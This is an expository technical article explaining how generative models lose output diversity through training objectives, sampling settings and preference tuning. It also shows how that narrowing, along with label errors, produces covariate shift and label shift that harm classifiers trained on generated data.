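# How lost diversity in generated data harms models trained on it: the covariate-shift account

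## Generated training data, diversity and covariate shift

A generative model learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, paragraphs or rows of a medical table, and produces new ones of the same kind. Many people want the output for its own sake. Others use it to train another model, because real data are expensive to collect and label or because privacy rules prevent access to the real records. Xu, Sun and Cheng (2023) describe the usual arrangement in *Utility Theory of Synthetic Data Generation*. A generator trains on real data, and a second model, such as a classifier, trains on the generator's samples instead of the real data. The second model is then used on real data it has never seen. The synthetic-to-real test measures the accuracy on real data of a classifier trained only on generated data.

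Classifiers trained on generated data often do worse than classifiers trained on real data, even when the generated samples look better. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained image classifiers on the output of thirteen text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompts contained only the class name, classifiers trained on images from newer models were less accurate on real photographs. They attribute this partly to low diversity, because each image looks right but the collection covers too little of the variety in real photographs. Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2018), in *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, had already treated this loss of diversity as a form of covariate shift in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one network makes samples and another tries to tell them from real ones.

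### A pet door

Suppose a company makes a pet door with a camera, which must open for dogs and stay shut for cats. Each picture from the camera is an input, x. The right answer, dog or cat, is its label, y. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of picture and label, and it always splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

The factor P(x) is how often each picture x appears, and P(y | x) is the probability of each label y given the picture. P_T is the true distribution at the real pet doors where the classifier will work, and P_G is the distribution of pictures the generator produces with given settings and prompts.

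The company trains its classifier on generated pictures. Let half the animals be dogs in both distributions, and let every picture show its species beyond doubt. The dogs, however, face different ways (the figures are invented):

| View of the dog | Share of real dogs | Share of generated dogs | Density ratio | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 50% | 85% | 0.59 | 2% |
| Side | 30% | 14% | 2.1 | 5% |
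| Behind | 20% | 1% | 20 | 40% |

The density ratio is P_T(x) divided by P_G(x). Dogs seen from behind are twenty times as common at the door as in the generated data, so their ratio is 20.

The risk of a classifier f is its expected loss, R(f) = E[L(y, f(x))], where L is the penalty for answering f(x) when the truth is y. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of a mistake. On generated dogs, the classifier in the table has a risk of 0.85 × 2% + 0.14 × 5% + 0.01 × 40%, or 2.8%. On real dogs, the same sum with the real shares gives 10.5%. Only the mix of views differs between the two calculations, so a test on held-out generated pictures would not have revealed the higher risk on real dogs.

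The skew in the example also occurs in real data. In *Structural Energy Guidance for View-Consistent Text-to-3D Generation*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 random images from LAION-2B, the web collection behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and sorted them by viewpoint with an automatic classifier. Frontal views clearly dominated, though the pilot was small and excluded images with uncertain classifications. A generator could therefore copy its own training data perfectly and still be too narrow for the pet door, because people photograph their dogs' faces, while a camera by a door records many dogs leaving. Whether P_G is narrow depends on the P_T it is compared with.

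The support of a distribution is, loosely, the set of inputs to which it gives probability. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it exactly as the set of points for which every open region around the point, however small, has positive probability. If the generator never drew a dog from behind, pictures of that view would lie in the support of P_T but outside that of P_G, and their density ratio would be infinite.

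### Three ways for the data to differ

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs differs between training and test, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. For generated training data, Santurkar and colleagues write this as P_G(x) ≠ P_T(x) with P_G(y | x) = P_T(y | x).

| | What differs | What stays the same | At the pet door |
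|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y given x) | Generated dogs rarely face away, but each one is a dog and has the label "dog" |
| Conditional shift | P(y given x) | Nothing need stay the same | The prompt "dog" sometimes yields a fox, which enters the data as "dog" |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x given y) | Dogs make up 80% of the generated set and 50% of real visitors, but look alike in both |

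Researchers use these terms inconsistently. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected the definitions then in use. One defined covariate shift as a change in P(y | x), the opposite of nearly everyone else's usage. They recommended "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions. They also called label shift "prior probability shift" and a changed label rule "concept shift", and both names remain common.

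The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out that covariate shift and label shift can occur together when the input determines the label. If every picture is clearly a dog or clearly a cat, an excess of dogs changes P(x) but not P(y | x). If some pictures are ambiguous, the excess can change P(y | x) too. For example, a certain blur might be equally common in pictures of dogs and of cats. It shows a dog half the time when the data has equal numbers of each animal, but 80% of the time in a generated set with 80% dogs.

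Requiring "the same P(y | x)" in training and test data raises a deeper difficulty, because a conditional probability has a definite value only where the inputs have probability. Chen and Xia show that when part of the test distribution lies outside the support of the training distribution, the average difference between the two label rules can take any value, and no sample can determine it. They instead compare the labels of nearby pairs of training and test inputs. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, avoid the problem by assuming a single label rule for all possible inputs and building both joint distributions from it. This assumption is natural for the pet door, since a dog seen from behind is a dog whether or not the generator ever produces such a picture, but generated data cannot confirm it for pictures that they do not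 contain.

### Which way the cause runs

In most of machine learning, covariate shift affects a finished model. For example, a face detector does well on every benchmark but fails on close-ups because its training set had none. When a classifier is trained on generated pictures, the generator's loss of diversity is itself the covariate shift, or one form of it, rather than the result of one. If the generator's training, settings and prompts lead it to draw few dogs from behind, such views are rarer in the classifier's training data than at real pet doors, and this mismatch causes the classifier to make mistakes.

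Moreno-Torres and colleagues similarly insist on separating a shift from its causes. One of the causes they list, sample selection bias, closely resembles a generator's loss of diversity. A survey that over-represents people who are easy to reach, such as students at the researcher's own university, produces a skewed sample, and the harm occurs when someone analyses it.

Lost diversity harms whatever is trained next, even though it does no harm to someone who wanted a single good picture of a dog. Zhang and colleagues describe an example in programs that use a fixed image generator to build three-dimensional objects. Such a program adjusts the object until its appearance from every angle is a probable image under the generator. Because the generator gives frontal views higher probability, the program tends to put a second face on the back of an animal's head, a defect known as the Janus problem.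 If the next model trained is another generator, the loss of diversity can compound.

### Missing dogs and impossible dogs

A difference between P_G(x) and P_T(x) has two halves. Real inputs may be rare or absent among the generated ones, which is diversity loss. Or the generator may produce inputs that could not be real, such as a dog with two faces, which is a loss of fidelity. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, sort the existing measures along the same line: fidelity metrics for how realistic the samples are, diversity metrics for how much of the real distribution they cover. (They go on to argue that every current metric of either kind is flawed.)

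Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, turned the distinction into mathematics. They split each distribution into a part that both share and a remainder:

P_T = β·μ + (1 − β)·ν_T

P_G = α·μ + (1 − α)·ν_G

Here μ is the part that the real and generated distributions share, ν_T is what the generator misses, and ν_G is what it adds. The weight β is recall, the fraction of the real distribution that the generator covers, and α is precision, the fraction of the generator's output that falls within the real distribution.

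When two distributions contain the same kinds of input in different amounts, they can be split in more than one way. If all the generated dogs count as realistic, precision (α) is 1 and recall (β) can be at most 0.59, with the missing 41% of the real distribution made up entirely of side and rear views. If the generator instead counts as covering everything, since all three views do occur, recall is 1, but precision drops to 0.05 and most of the frontal pictures count as surplus. Both descriptions are correct, so Sajjadi and colleagues report a whole curve of attainable precision and recall pairs instead of two numbers. For the pet door, the first description is more sensible because there is nothing wrong with any single picture. If a tenth of the generated dogs had two faces, precision could not exceed 0.9 on any split.

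Whether generated data has lost diversity depends on which kinds of input we distinguish. Comparing images pixel by pixel would draw distinctions that are too fine. A generator that left a faint artificial texture on every image would then have zero precision and zero recall, because it would produce no possible photograph and miss every real one, even if its pictures showed dogs from every side in the right proportions. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore compare images by features that a trained network extracts, and sort these into clusters.

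Poor fidelity and poor diversity both change P(x), so a covariate shift is not in itself evidence of diversity loss. A common check is to train a classifier to tell real images from generated ones. If it succeeds, the distributions differ. But Sajjadi and colleagues warn that it may succeed on barely visible artefacts alone, and a generator with excellent coverage would then look as bad as one that produces only faces. Real failures also tend to combine the two problems. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on scenes from a game engine. The detector worked well on rendered test scenes but failed badly in a real car. The engine had rendered the roadside with a very crude texture, which is poor fidelity, and used the same texture everywhere, which is poor diversity. The account doesn't show how much each contributed.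 Adamkiewicz and colleagues likewise found both narrow coverage and degraded fine texture in recent image generators.

### From a shift to an error

Even a proven loss of diversity may not harm a model trained on the generated data. Whether it does depends on the quality of the generated inputs, the accuracy of the relation between inputs and labels, and the suitability of the model being trained. These factors correspond roughly to the three terms into which Xu and colleagues divide the gap between a model trained on generated data and one trained on real data.

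Covariate shift assumes that P(y | x), the probability of each label given the picture, stays the same. If foxes are labelled as dogs, the classifier learns a wrong rule, and adding rear views will not fix it. P(y | x) can also change when every label is correct. A dim shape seen from behind might be either a cat or a dog. If the generator drops rear views of dogs but keeps those of cats, nearly every such shape in the training set will be a cat, so P(y | x) changes along with P(x). The pet-door example avoids this problem only because it rules out ambiguous pictures.

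Odunlami and colleagues divide real-world error into error on inputs the generator covers and error on inputs it doesn't. For covered inputs, the generated data contain some evidence about the right answer, though little where the density ratio is large. They contain none for uncovered inputs, so a classifier can be nearly perfect on generated data and still be wrong about almost every uncovered picture.

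Whether the trained model can cope with the new proportions depends largely on whether it is misspecified, meaning that its class contains no exact description of how labels depend on inputs. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) present this as a recurring theme of research on covariate shift. The shift biases a model that is too simple for its task, because such a model cannot fit all inputs well and training favors the most frequent ones. Xu and colleagues show that when the model can express the true rule, training on generated data can work about as well as training on real data, even if the inputs are distributed differently.

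A more flexible model, which that result seems to recommend, may make things worse on inputs the generated data doesn't cover. Odunlami and colleagues prove that the worst case on those inputs gets worse as the model class grows richer, because a richer class includes more classifiers that fit the generated data and are wrong everywhere else. Ordinary training won't necessarily pick one of those classifiers, but nothing in the generated data rules them out. It therefore matters a great deal whether the generator produces images of dogs seen from behind one time in a hundred or never.

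## How a generator comes to cover less than its training data

Narrow training data produce a narrow generator, but generators also lose variety that their training data contain. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared the output of language and image generators with their training data and found the output less varied in every comparison. Some of the loss occurs during training, some when a user draws samples, and a good deal during the later tuning that makes the output more pleasing or useful. The theory below sets aside the effect of narrow training data by assuming that the training data are a random sample from P_T.

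### What the objective punishes

Training adjusts a generator to reduce some measure of the difference between P_G and P_T. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has two directions:

Forward: D(P_T ‖ P_G) = Σ P_T(x) · log [P_T(x) / P_G(x)]

Reverse: D(P_G ‖ P_T) = Σ P_G(x) · log [P_G(x) / P_T(x)]

The forward divergence is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over real inputs. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning image generators, points out that this divergence grows without limit as P_G(x) approaches zero for any real input. The reverse divergence averages over generated inputs instead, so a real input that the generator never produces adds nothing to it. Unrealistic samples make it large. For the dogs at the pet door, the forward divergence is 0.56 and the reverse is 0.31. If the generator replaced its last few rear views with frontal ones, the forward divergence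 would become infinite, while the reverse would rise only to 0.36.

Both divergences are zero when P_G equals P_T, so the direction matters only if the generator cannot match the data exactly. Suppose the real data form two equal peaks, at −3 and +3, each a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and the generator can produce only a single Gaussian.

| Generator's Gaussian | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
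|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3.16 (spans both peaks) | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 (sits on one peak) | 8.3 | 0.69 |

Minimizing the forward divergence gives the wide curve, which has the same mean and variance as the data. It covers both peaks, but a quarter of its samples fall between −1 and 1, where only 2% of the real data lie. Minimizing the reverse divergence gives a curve on one peak. Nearly all its samples look real, but it misses the other peak, which contains half the data.

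Language models usually train by maximizing the probability they give to real text. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* that this minimizes the forward divergence, because the remaining term, the average of log P_T(x), does not depend on the generator. This training should protect rare inputs, but it does so strongly only when the generator gives them a probability near zero. If a generator produces a group with a 1% share ten times too rarely, its forward divergence rises by only 0.014. Rare groups can therefore become much rarer with little increase in the divergence, which matters more when one generator trains on another's output.

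### Why adversarial training drops groups

A GAN's training objective does not directly penalize the generator for real pictures it fails to produce. The generator is trained to raise the average score that a second network, the discriminator, gives its samples. If the discriminator stayed fixed, the generator could maximize that average by producing the single highest-scoring picture over and over. But the discriminator adapts. If all the generated dogs face the camera, it learns to score frontal pictures lower, and the generator may shift to side views, then to something else, without ever covering all views at once.

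Santurkar and colleagues saw something like this chase in two of the five GANs they studied, where the most common group varied widely during training. A generator can also get stuck. In BEGAN, another of the five, the same groups dominated throughout training.

A perfect discriminator would not fully solve the problem. With one, the original GAN objective amounts to minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of P_T and P_G with their average and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. A generator that left out a fifth of the real data but kept the rest in the right proportions would have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.075, even though its forward divergence would be infinite.

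### Too few examples, too few dimensions

A training set is itself narrower than the distribution it comes from. If 5,000 pictures are drawn at random from 1,000 equally common kinds, on average about seven kinds will be missing, and the rest will occur in uneven numbers. Entropy, Σ P(x) · log [1/P(x)], measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and the exponential of entropy can be read as an effective number of kinds. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) starts from the classical result that a sample of n items from r kinds has, on average, an entropy about (r − 1)/2n lower than that of the distribution. In this example the shortfall is about 0.1, which reduces the effective number of kinds from 1,000 to about 900.

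Researchers tested whether this matters for real generators by training StyleGAN-XL, a large GAN, on 100,000, 500,000 and a million ImageNet photographs. The diversity of the generated pictures rose markedly with the size of the training set, as measured by the Vendi score, which estimates an effective number of dissimilar pictures. A diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise step by step, showed a similar pattern when trained on between 17,500 and 70,000 faces.

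But small training sets cannot explain the whole gap. Farnia and colleagues also compared real and generated collections of equal size, up to 20,000 images, and the generated collections scored lower at every size. Drawing 20,000 times from a million training images would produce few repeats and nearly as much variety as new real images, so the generators had lost variety present in their training data.

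The size of the generator's random input, or latent vector, can also limit what it covers. If a GAN turns 100 random numbers into a picture of 10,000 pixels, its outputs lie on a surface of at most 100 dimensions, which cannot fill the space of possible pictures. Technically, almost every real picture could then lie outside the support of P_G. But real pictures also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the practical harm depends on whether 100 dimensions are enough for that variation.

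Having enough input dimensions does not guarantee coverage either. Santurkar and colleagues trained a GAN that took 200 random numbers as input on a 75-dimensional Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. The variance of the generated points instead fell from one direction to the next. Points far out in the low-variance directions became too rare, a defect the researchers call boundary distortion.

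### Temperature, truncation and guidance

Even a generator that has learned P_T well may produce narrow output, because users often prefer safe samples to varied ones. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a temperature t changes each token's probability p to p^(1/t), rescaled so that the total is 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares these to 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. Dividing by their total, 0.54, gives about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The effect compounds over a text, so one that takes the least likely option at three such points becomes about 157 times rarer.

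Truncation reduces some probabilities to exactly zero, which temperature does only when t is zero and the model always picks the likeliest token ("greedy" decoding). Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, often 90%, and discards the others. In the example above, it would eliminate the third token, so every text containing that token at that point would leave the support of P_G. In a GAN, truncation means drawing the latent vector only from the middle of its range, which removes unusual pictures.

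Image generators that work from a prompt mostly use classifier-free guidance. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference by a factor g. Roughly, the samples then follow a density proportional to

P_G(x | c)^g / P_G(x)^(g − 1)

where c is the prompt. With g = 1, this is the model's own distribution. A higher g favors pictures that the prompt makes much more likely, which tend to be plain, typical examples. Where P_G(x) is nearly constant, guidance simply raises the density to the power g. A Gaussian density is proportional to exp[−(x − m)²/2s²], where m is the mean and s² the variance. Raising it to the power g gives exp[−g(x − m)²/2s²], a Gaussian with variance s²/g. At g = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, samples more than two of the original standard deviations from the mean would fall from one in 22 to about one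 in 23 million. Real guidance is messier than this idealized case, but it pulls in the same direction.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, measured what this does to training data. They generated 1.3 million images in each of 54 configurations, varying the generator, prompts and guidance scale, and trained an ImageNet classifier on each set. They defined recognizability as how well an existing classifier identifies the intended class in the generated images, and diversity as the spread of image features within a class. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion with prompts based on captions of real ImageNet photographs.

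| Guidance scale | Recognizability | Diversity | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.484 | 0.800 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 0.573 | 0.757 | 55.0% |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.675 | 51.1% |
| 7.5 | 0.725 | 0.632 | 40.4% |
| 10 | 0.730 | 0.621 | 33.6% |

The prompts also affected diversity and accuracy. At a guidance scale of 2, prompts with only the class name gave a diversity of 0.718 and an accuracy of 47.8%, compared with 0.757 and 55.0% for the captions. Sentences that a language model wrote around the class name gave the highest diversity, 0.850, but recognizability fell to 0.315 and accuracy to 38.4%.

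Measured diversity does not explain every result in the table. Between guidance scales of 7.5 and 10, diversity hardly changed but accuracy fell by nearly seven points, so strong guidance probably also damages the images in some other way. When Fan and colleagues compared the 1,000 classes at fixed settings, classes with more recognizable images gained more from extra data, while diversity made almost no difference. They suspect that diversity measurements are too noisy for individual classes. They attribute the remaining disadvantage relative to real photographs mainly to concepts that the generators could not draw correctly.

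### Tuning for approval

Most released models go through post-training, often supervised fine-tuning on example answers followed by preference tuning or other reinforcement learning. The second step makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The score, or reward, may come from a network that predicts human ratings. Maximizing average reward has the same weakness as maximizing a discriminator's average score, because in both cases the best strategy is to repeat the top-scoring output.

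Developers therefore often subtract a penalty, β times the reverse divergence from the model as it was before tuning, P_0. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the resulting optimum:

P_G(x) = P_0(x) · exp[r(x)/β] / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every output that was possible before tuning remains possible, and the paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. That is true only in the narrowest sense. Suppose two styles of picture are equally common before tuning and earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. With β = 0.02, the first becomes e⁵, or about 148, times as common as the second.

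The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links narrowing under reinforcement learning to the reverse direction of the divergence. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only restrains. The formula supports the second explanation, at least in part, because the optimum is already lopsided, so even a model that matched it perfectly would be narrow.

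Experiments on image models show how large the effect can be. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned the image generator FLUX with several methods, using a reward model trained on human preferences. They then tested the tuned models on 3,200 prompts that asked for different faces, art styles, layouts and lighting. One method, Flow-GRPO, raised the reward from 0.310 to 0.367 but cut the score for style coverage from 0.179 to 0.044. The model tuned with it also produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people. Chen and colleagues trace this to the reward model's bias towards smooth, glossy pictures.

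This narrowing is not inevitable. Another method, SRPO, improved three of the four diversity scores and lowered only the lighting score, and their own method, which corrects the reward for its bias, improved all four. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that every reward reduced diversity, some faster than others, and that guidance reduced it further. Reward tuning may help explain why Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer text-to-image models are worse sources of training data.

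In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tracked the loss of diversity through each stage of a language model's training. They used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published it after every stage. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

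| Version | Fine-tuning on examples | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity came from fine-tuning, which minimizes the forward divergence and should cover its data well. It probably did, but the Think version's data was narrow, with about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two other models, so the resulting model was narrow too. Instruct's examples came from more sources, and it kept more diversity at that stage. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data sources, because Instruct's fine-tuning began from the already fine-tuned Think model.

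Part of the drop in diversity came from losing wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Losing wrong answers improves the fidelity of training data, so only the drop that remains among correct answers counts as diversity loss.

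### What a change of settings can restore

A user can recover the distribution that a model learned by switching off temperature, truncation and guidance. Wu and Farnia gave language models the first few tokens of passages from the models' training data and compared the continuations with the real ones. For the first-generation OLMo, the effective number of distinguishable continuations was 219 with greedy decoding, 287 with nucleus sampling and 297 with plain sampling, against 339 in the training data. Plain sampling closed about two-thirds of the gap between greedy decoding and the training data. The rest of the gap comes from the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.

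Raising the temperature above 1 gives more probability to neglected text, but also to nonsense. Suppose 20 of the 50,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary are acceptable at some point in a text. The model divides 99% of the probability equally among them and the other 1% equally among the rest. Raising the temperature to 2 cuts the acceptable tokens' share to 17%. Verine and colleagues prove for a similar case that recall, the share of real text that the model covers, must eventually fall as the temperature rises. They recommend training for coverage first, then lowering the temperature if quality needs to improve.

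In programming tests, raising the temperature restored only part of the lost diversity. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tried twelve temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0. The model did best at 2.6, where it solved 91% of problems at least once in a hundred attempts, but its correct programs still differed less in structure than those of a model fine-tuned for variety (0.175 against 0.264 on a scale of structural difference). No temperature closed that gap. Karouzos and colleagues instead made the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning. Accuracy fell on hard tasks, and diversity did not recover.

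Changing the sampling settings also cannot recover groups that a GAN never learned to produce. Prompts can help when a model is able to produce a kind of picture but rarely does, as the captions did for Stable Diffusion. Lowering the guidance scale also helps, but when Fan and colleagues reduced it from 2 to 1.5, recognizability dropped as diversity rose. The extra variety may have come from unusual but genuine members of each class, or from pictures of something else under the same label.

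## When generated labels keep their meaning

Covariate shift requires P_G(y | x) = P_T(y | x), which means that a generated picture must have the same chance of being a dog as an identical picture from the pet door. Whether this holds depends partly on how the generated pictures get their labels.

The company can choose the label before generating the picture. It asks for a dog and labels whatever comes back "dog". Formally, it draws a label from P_G(y) and then a picture from P_G(x | y). Santurkar and colleagues did this when they trained a separate GAN on each of two classes and gave every sample the class of the GAN that made it. Anyone who builds a training set by prompting an image model with class names does the same, and *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images* (2025) describes the results as images that "inherently carry accurate labels".

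Alternatively, the company can generate pictures without requesting a class and label them afterwards with an annotator, a classifier trained on real data. Santurkar and colleagues used this method to study mode collapse. P_G(y | x) is then the annotator's labeling rule, which a narrower generator cannot change. When the company requests a class instead, P_G(y | x) depends on what the generator draws for each class.

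### When one class narrows

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label in data with requested labels:

P_G(y | x) = P_G(x | y) · P_G(y) / P_G(x)

For two classes it is easier to work with the odds:

P_G(dog | x) / P_G(cat | x) = [P_G(x | dog) / P_G(x | cat)] · [P_G(dog) / P_G(cat)]

Suppose nine in ten of the dim shapes seen from behind at the pet door are dogs, so the odds of dog to cat are 9 to 1. The company's generator makes rear views of dogs at one-twentieth of the right rate. If it makes rear views of cats at the right rate, the odds fall to 0.45 to 1, and only 31% of the generated shapes are dogs. A classifier that learns the generated data perfectly will call every such shape a cat and be wrong about nine in ten of them at the door, even though every generated picture was labeled correctly.

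If rear views of cats had also become twenty times rarer, the odds would have stayed at 9 to 1. In general, P(y | x) stays the same if the generator changes the frequency of every class by the same factor at any given x. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) gives an equivalent condition for generators with the right class proportions, which is that P_G(x | y) / P_G(x) must equal P_T(x | y) / P_T(x) for real inputs.

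A one-dimensional example shows how badly this can fail. Let two equally common classes follow Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1, the left class centred on −1 and the right class on 1. The generator reproduces the right class perfectly but shrinks the left class to a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = −0.5, the densities are:

| | Left class | Right class | Probability of the right class |
|---|---|---|---|
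| Real data | 0.352 | 0.130 | 0.27 |
| Generated data | 0.000015 | 0.130 | 0.9999 |

Every generated sample is a plausible member of its class, and those from the left class are the most typical of that class. Yet the best classifier for the generated data labels a point "left" only if it lies between about −1.32 and −0.72. This classifier is wrong on 40% of real data, compared with 15.9% for the best classifier for real data, which splits the line at 0.

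Narrowing both classes equally does less damage. If both had a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability of the right-hand class at −0.5 would be 0.02 instead of 0.27, but the best boundary would stay at 0. The classifier would be far too confident but would make no more mistakes on real data. Its error rate on generated data would drop to 2.3%, because the classes would hardly overlap. Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021) used this effect in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*. They varied the sampling temperature of flow models, which turn Gaussian noise into images by reversible steps, to make datasets that resemble standard benchmarks but have almost any desired Bayes error (the error rate of the best possible classifier).

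Santurkar and colleagues illustrate boundary distortion with a two-dimensional version of the example in the table. Both real classes are round Gaussians, and the generated version of one has a hundredth of the variance along one axis. They attribute the resulting skew in the classifier's boundary to covariate shift. But if each generated point is labeled with the class it was generated from, Bayes' rule implies that P(y | x) has changed wherever the classes overlap, so the example doesn't meet their own definition of covariate shift.

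If the two real classes have equal variance, strict covariate shift would not produce a lasting skew in this case. The log-odds are then linear in the input (2x in the one-dimensional example), and their classifier, logistic regression, can fit that form exactly. With enough data labelled by the true rule, it would find the right boundary however narrow one class had become. For their image experiments, they checked the covariate-shift assumption by measuring how often an annotator agreed with the requested labels, but in the one-dimensional example this agreement would rise from 84% to 92% as the left class narrowed.

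### When one class is too common

The other factor in Bayes' rule is the proportion of each class. If the generator reproduces both Gaussians perfectly but draws 90% of its samples from the left class, the odds of the right class are one ninth of their true value at every x. The best boundary for the generated data then moves from 0 to ½ · log 9, or 1.10. A classifier with that boundary misclassifies 54% of the real right class and 1.8% of the left. Its error rate is 7.0% on the generated data and 27.9% on balanced real data.

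This is label shift, since each class looks the same as before. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that definitions of shifts often leave open what happens to the distributions they do not mention. For label shift, P(y | x) is one of these, and by Bayes' rule it must change wherever classes overlap. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) explains the difference between P(x | y) and P(y | x) with handwritten digits. The intention to write a 7 causes the image, so the number of people writing 7s affects the probability that an ambiguous scrawl is a 7, but not what a 7 looks like.

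Label shift is easy to undo when the real class proportions are known, by multiplying the classifier's odds for the right-hand class by a single factor, here nine. No single factor can undo the narrowing of one class. In the earlier example, the odds of the right-hand class are about 24,000 times too high at −0.5 but ten times too low at −1.

### When the prompt yields something else

So far every sample has belonged to the class that the company asked for, but real generators also produce images of the wrong thing. *Fake it till you make it* (2022) used Stable Diffusion to imitate ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found wrong objects under several class names. "Papillon" is a breed of dog, but also the French word for butterfly. "Green mamba" is a snake, but some of the pictures showed a car of that name. Adding a broader category to the prompt could introduce more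 errors. WordNet, a lexical database, lists the shih-tzu under "toy dog", and many of the pictures generated with that category showed dog-shaped toys.

*Diversity and Diffusion* (2023) measured the benefit of better prompts. A classifier trained on ImageNet recognized 80.8% of real pictures but only 68.5% of those that Stable Diffusion made from the original class descriptions. After the researchers reworded the prompts for 105 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy on the generated pictures rose to 72.2%. If accuracy on the other classes stayed the same, it must have risen by about 35 points on the reworded ones. The remaining gap may not all come from label errors, because the classifier may also fail on correct pictures that look unlike its training data.

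*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes pairs of generated bird pictures in which the researchers tried to control individual attributes. Even after filtering the pictures with a classifier, they could show only that the remaining error rate was at most roughly 10%. Errors in the species itself may well be less common.

Wrong objects in the generated images are unlikely to explain why newer image models make worse training data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that when prompts contained only the class name, image models that scored higher for following prompts tended to produce less accurate classifiers. Those scores measure things like the colour, number and position of objects, so a model could score well and still draw a butterfly for "papillon", a breed of dog. But classifiers trained on real photographs also recognized the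 generated images comparatively well, which would be surprising if many showed the wrong object.

A text generator can distort P(y | x) by following its prompt too closely. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) reports this for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When a language model was prompted for a question with the answer "false", it tended to give the answer away with words such as "only". The label was correct, but "only" became better evidence for "false" than it is in real questions. Results improved when the model rephrased the question without the answer in its prompt.

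### Labels from an annotator

*Generate, Annotate, and Learn* (He, Nassar and colleagues, 2021) compared the two labelling methods on the same generated inputs. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write examples for a given label. They added these texts to the real data used to train a classifier, RoBERTa, once with the requested labels and once with labels from an annotator. The table gives scores on real examples from four language tasks.

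| Training data | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 94.8 | 78.8 | 90.1 | 63.6 |
| With generated texts, requested labels | 92.9 | 74.4 | 86.0 | 58.4 |
| With generated texts, annotator's labels | 95.4 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 65.2 |

Training on the generated texts lowered every score when they had the requested labels and raised every score when they had the annotator's. P_G(x) was the same in both cases, so a lack of diversity cannot explain the harm. For RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, a person also labelled 100 of the generated examples. The requested labels matched the person's on 72% of them, and the annotator's labels matched on 90%.

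Part of the annotator's advantage came from soft labels, which give a probability for every class instead of a single answer. In a separate test on texts that GPT-2 wrote without a requested label, replacing soft labels with the annotator's top answer lowered the RTE score from 81.4 to 80.7, still above the 78.8 for real data alone. On CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the same change eliminated the gain.

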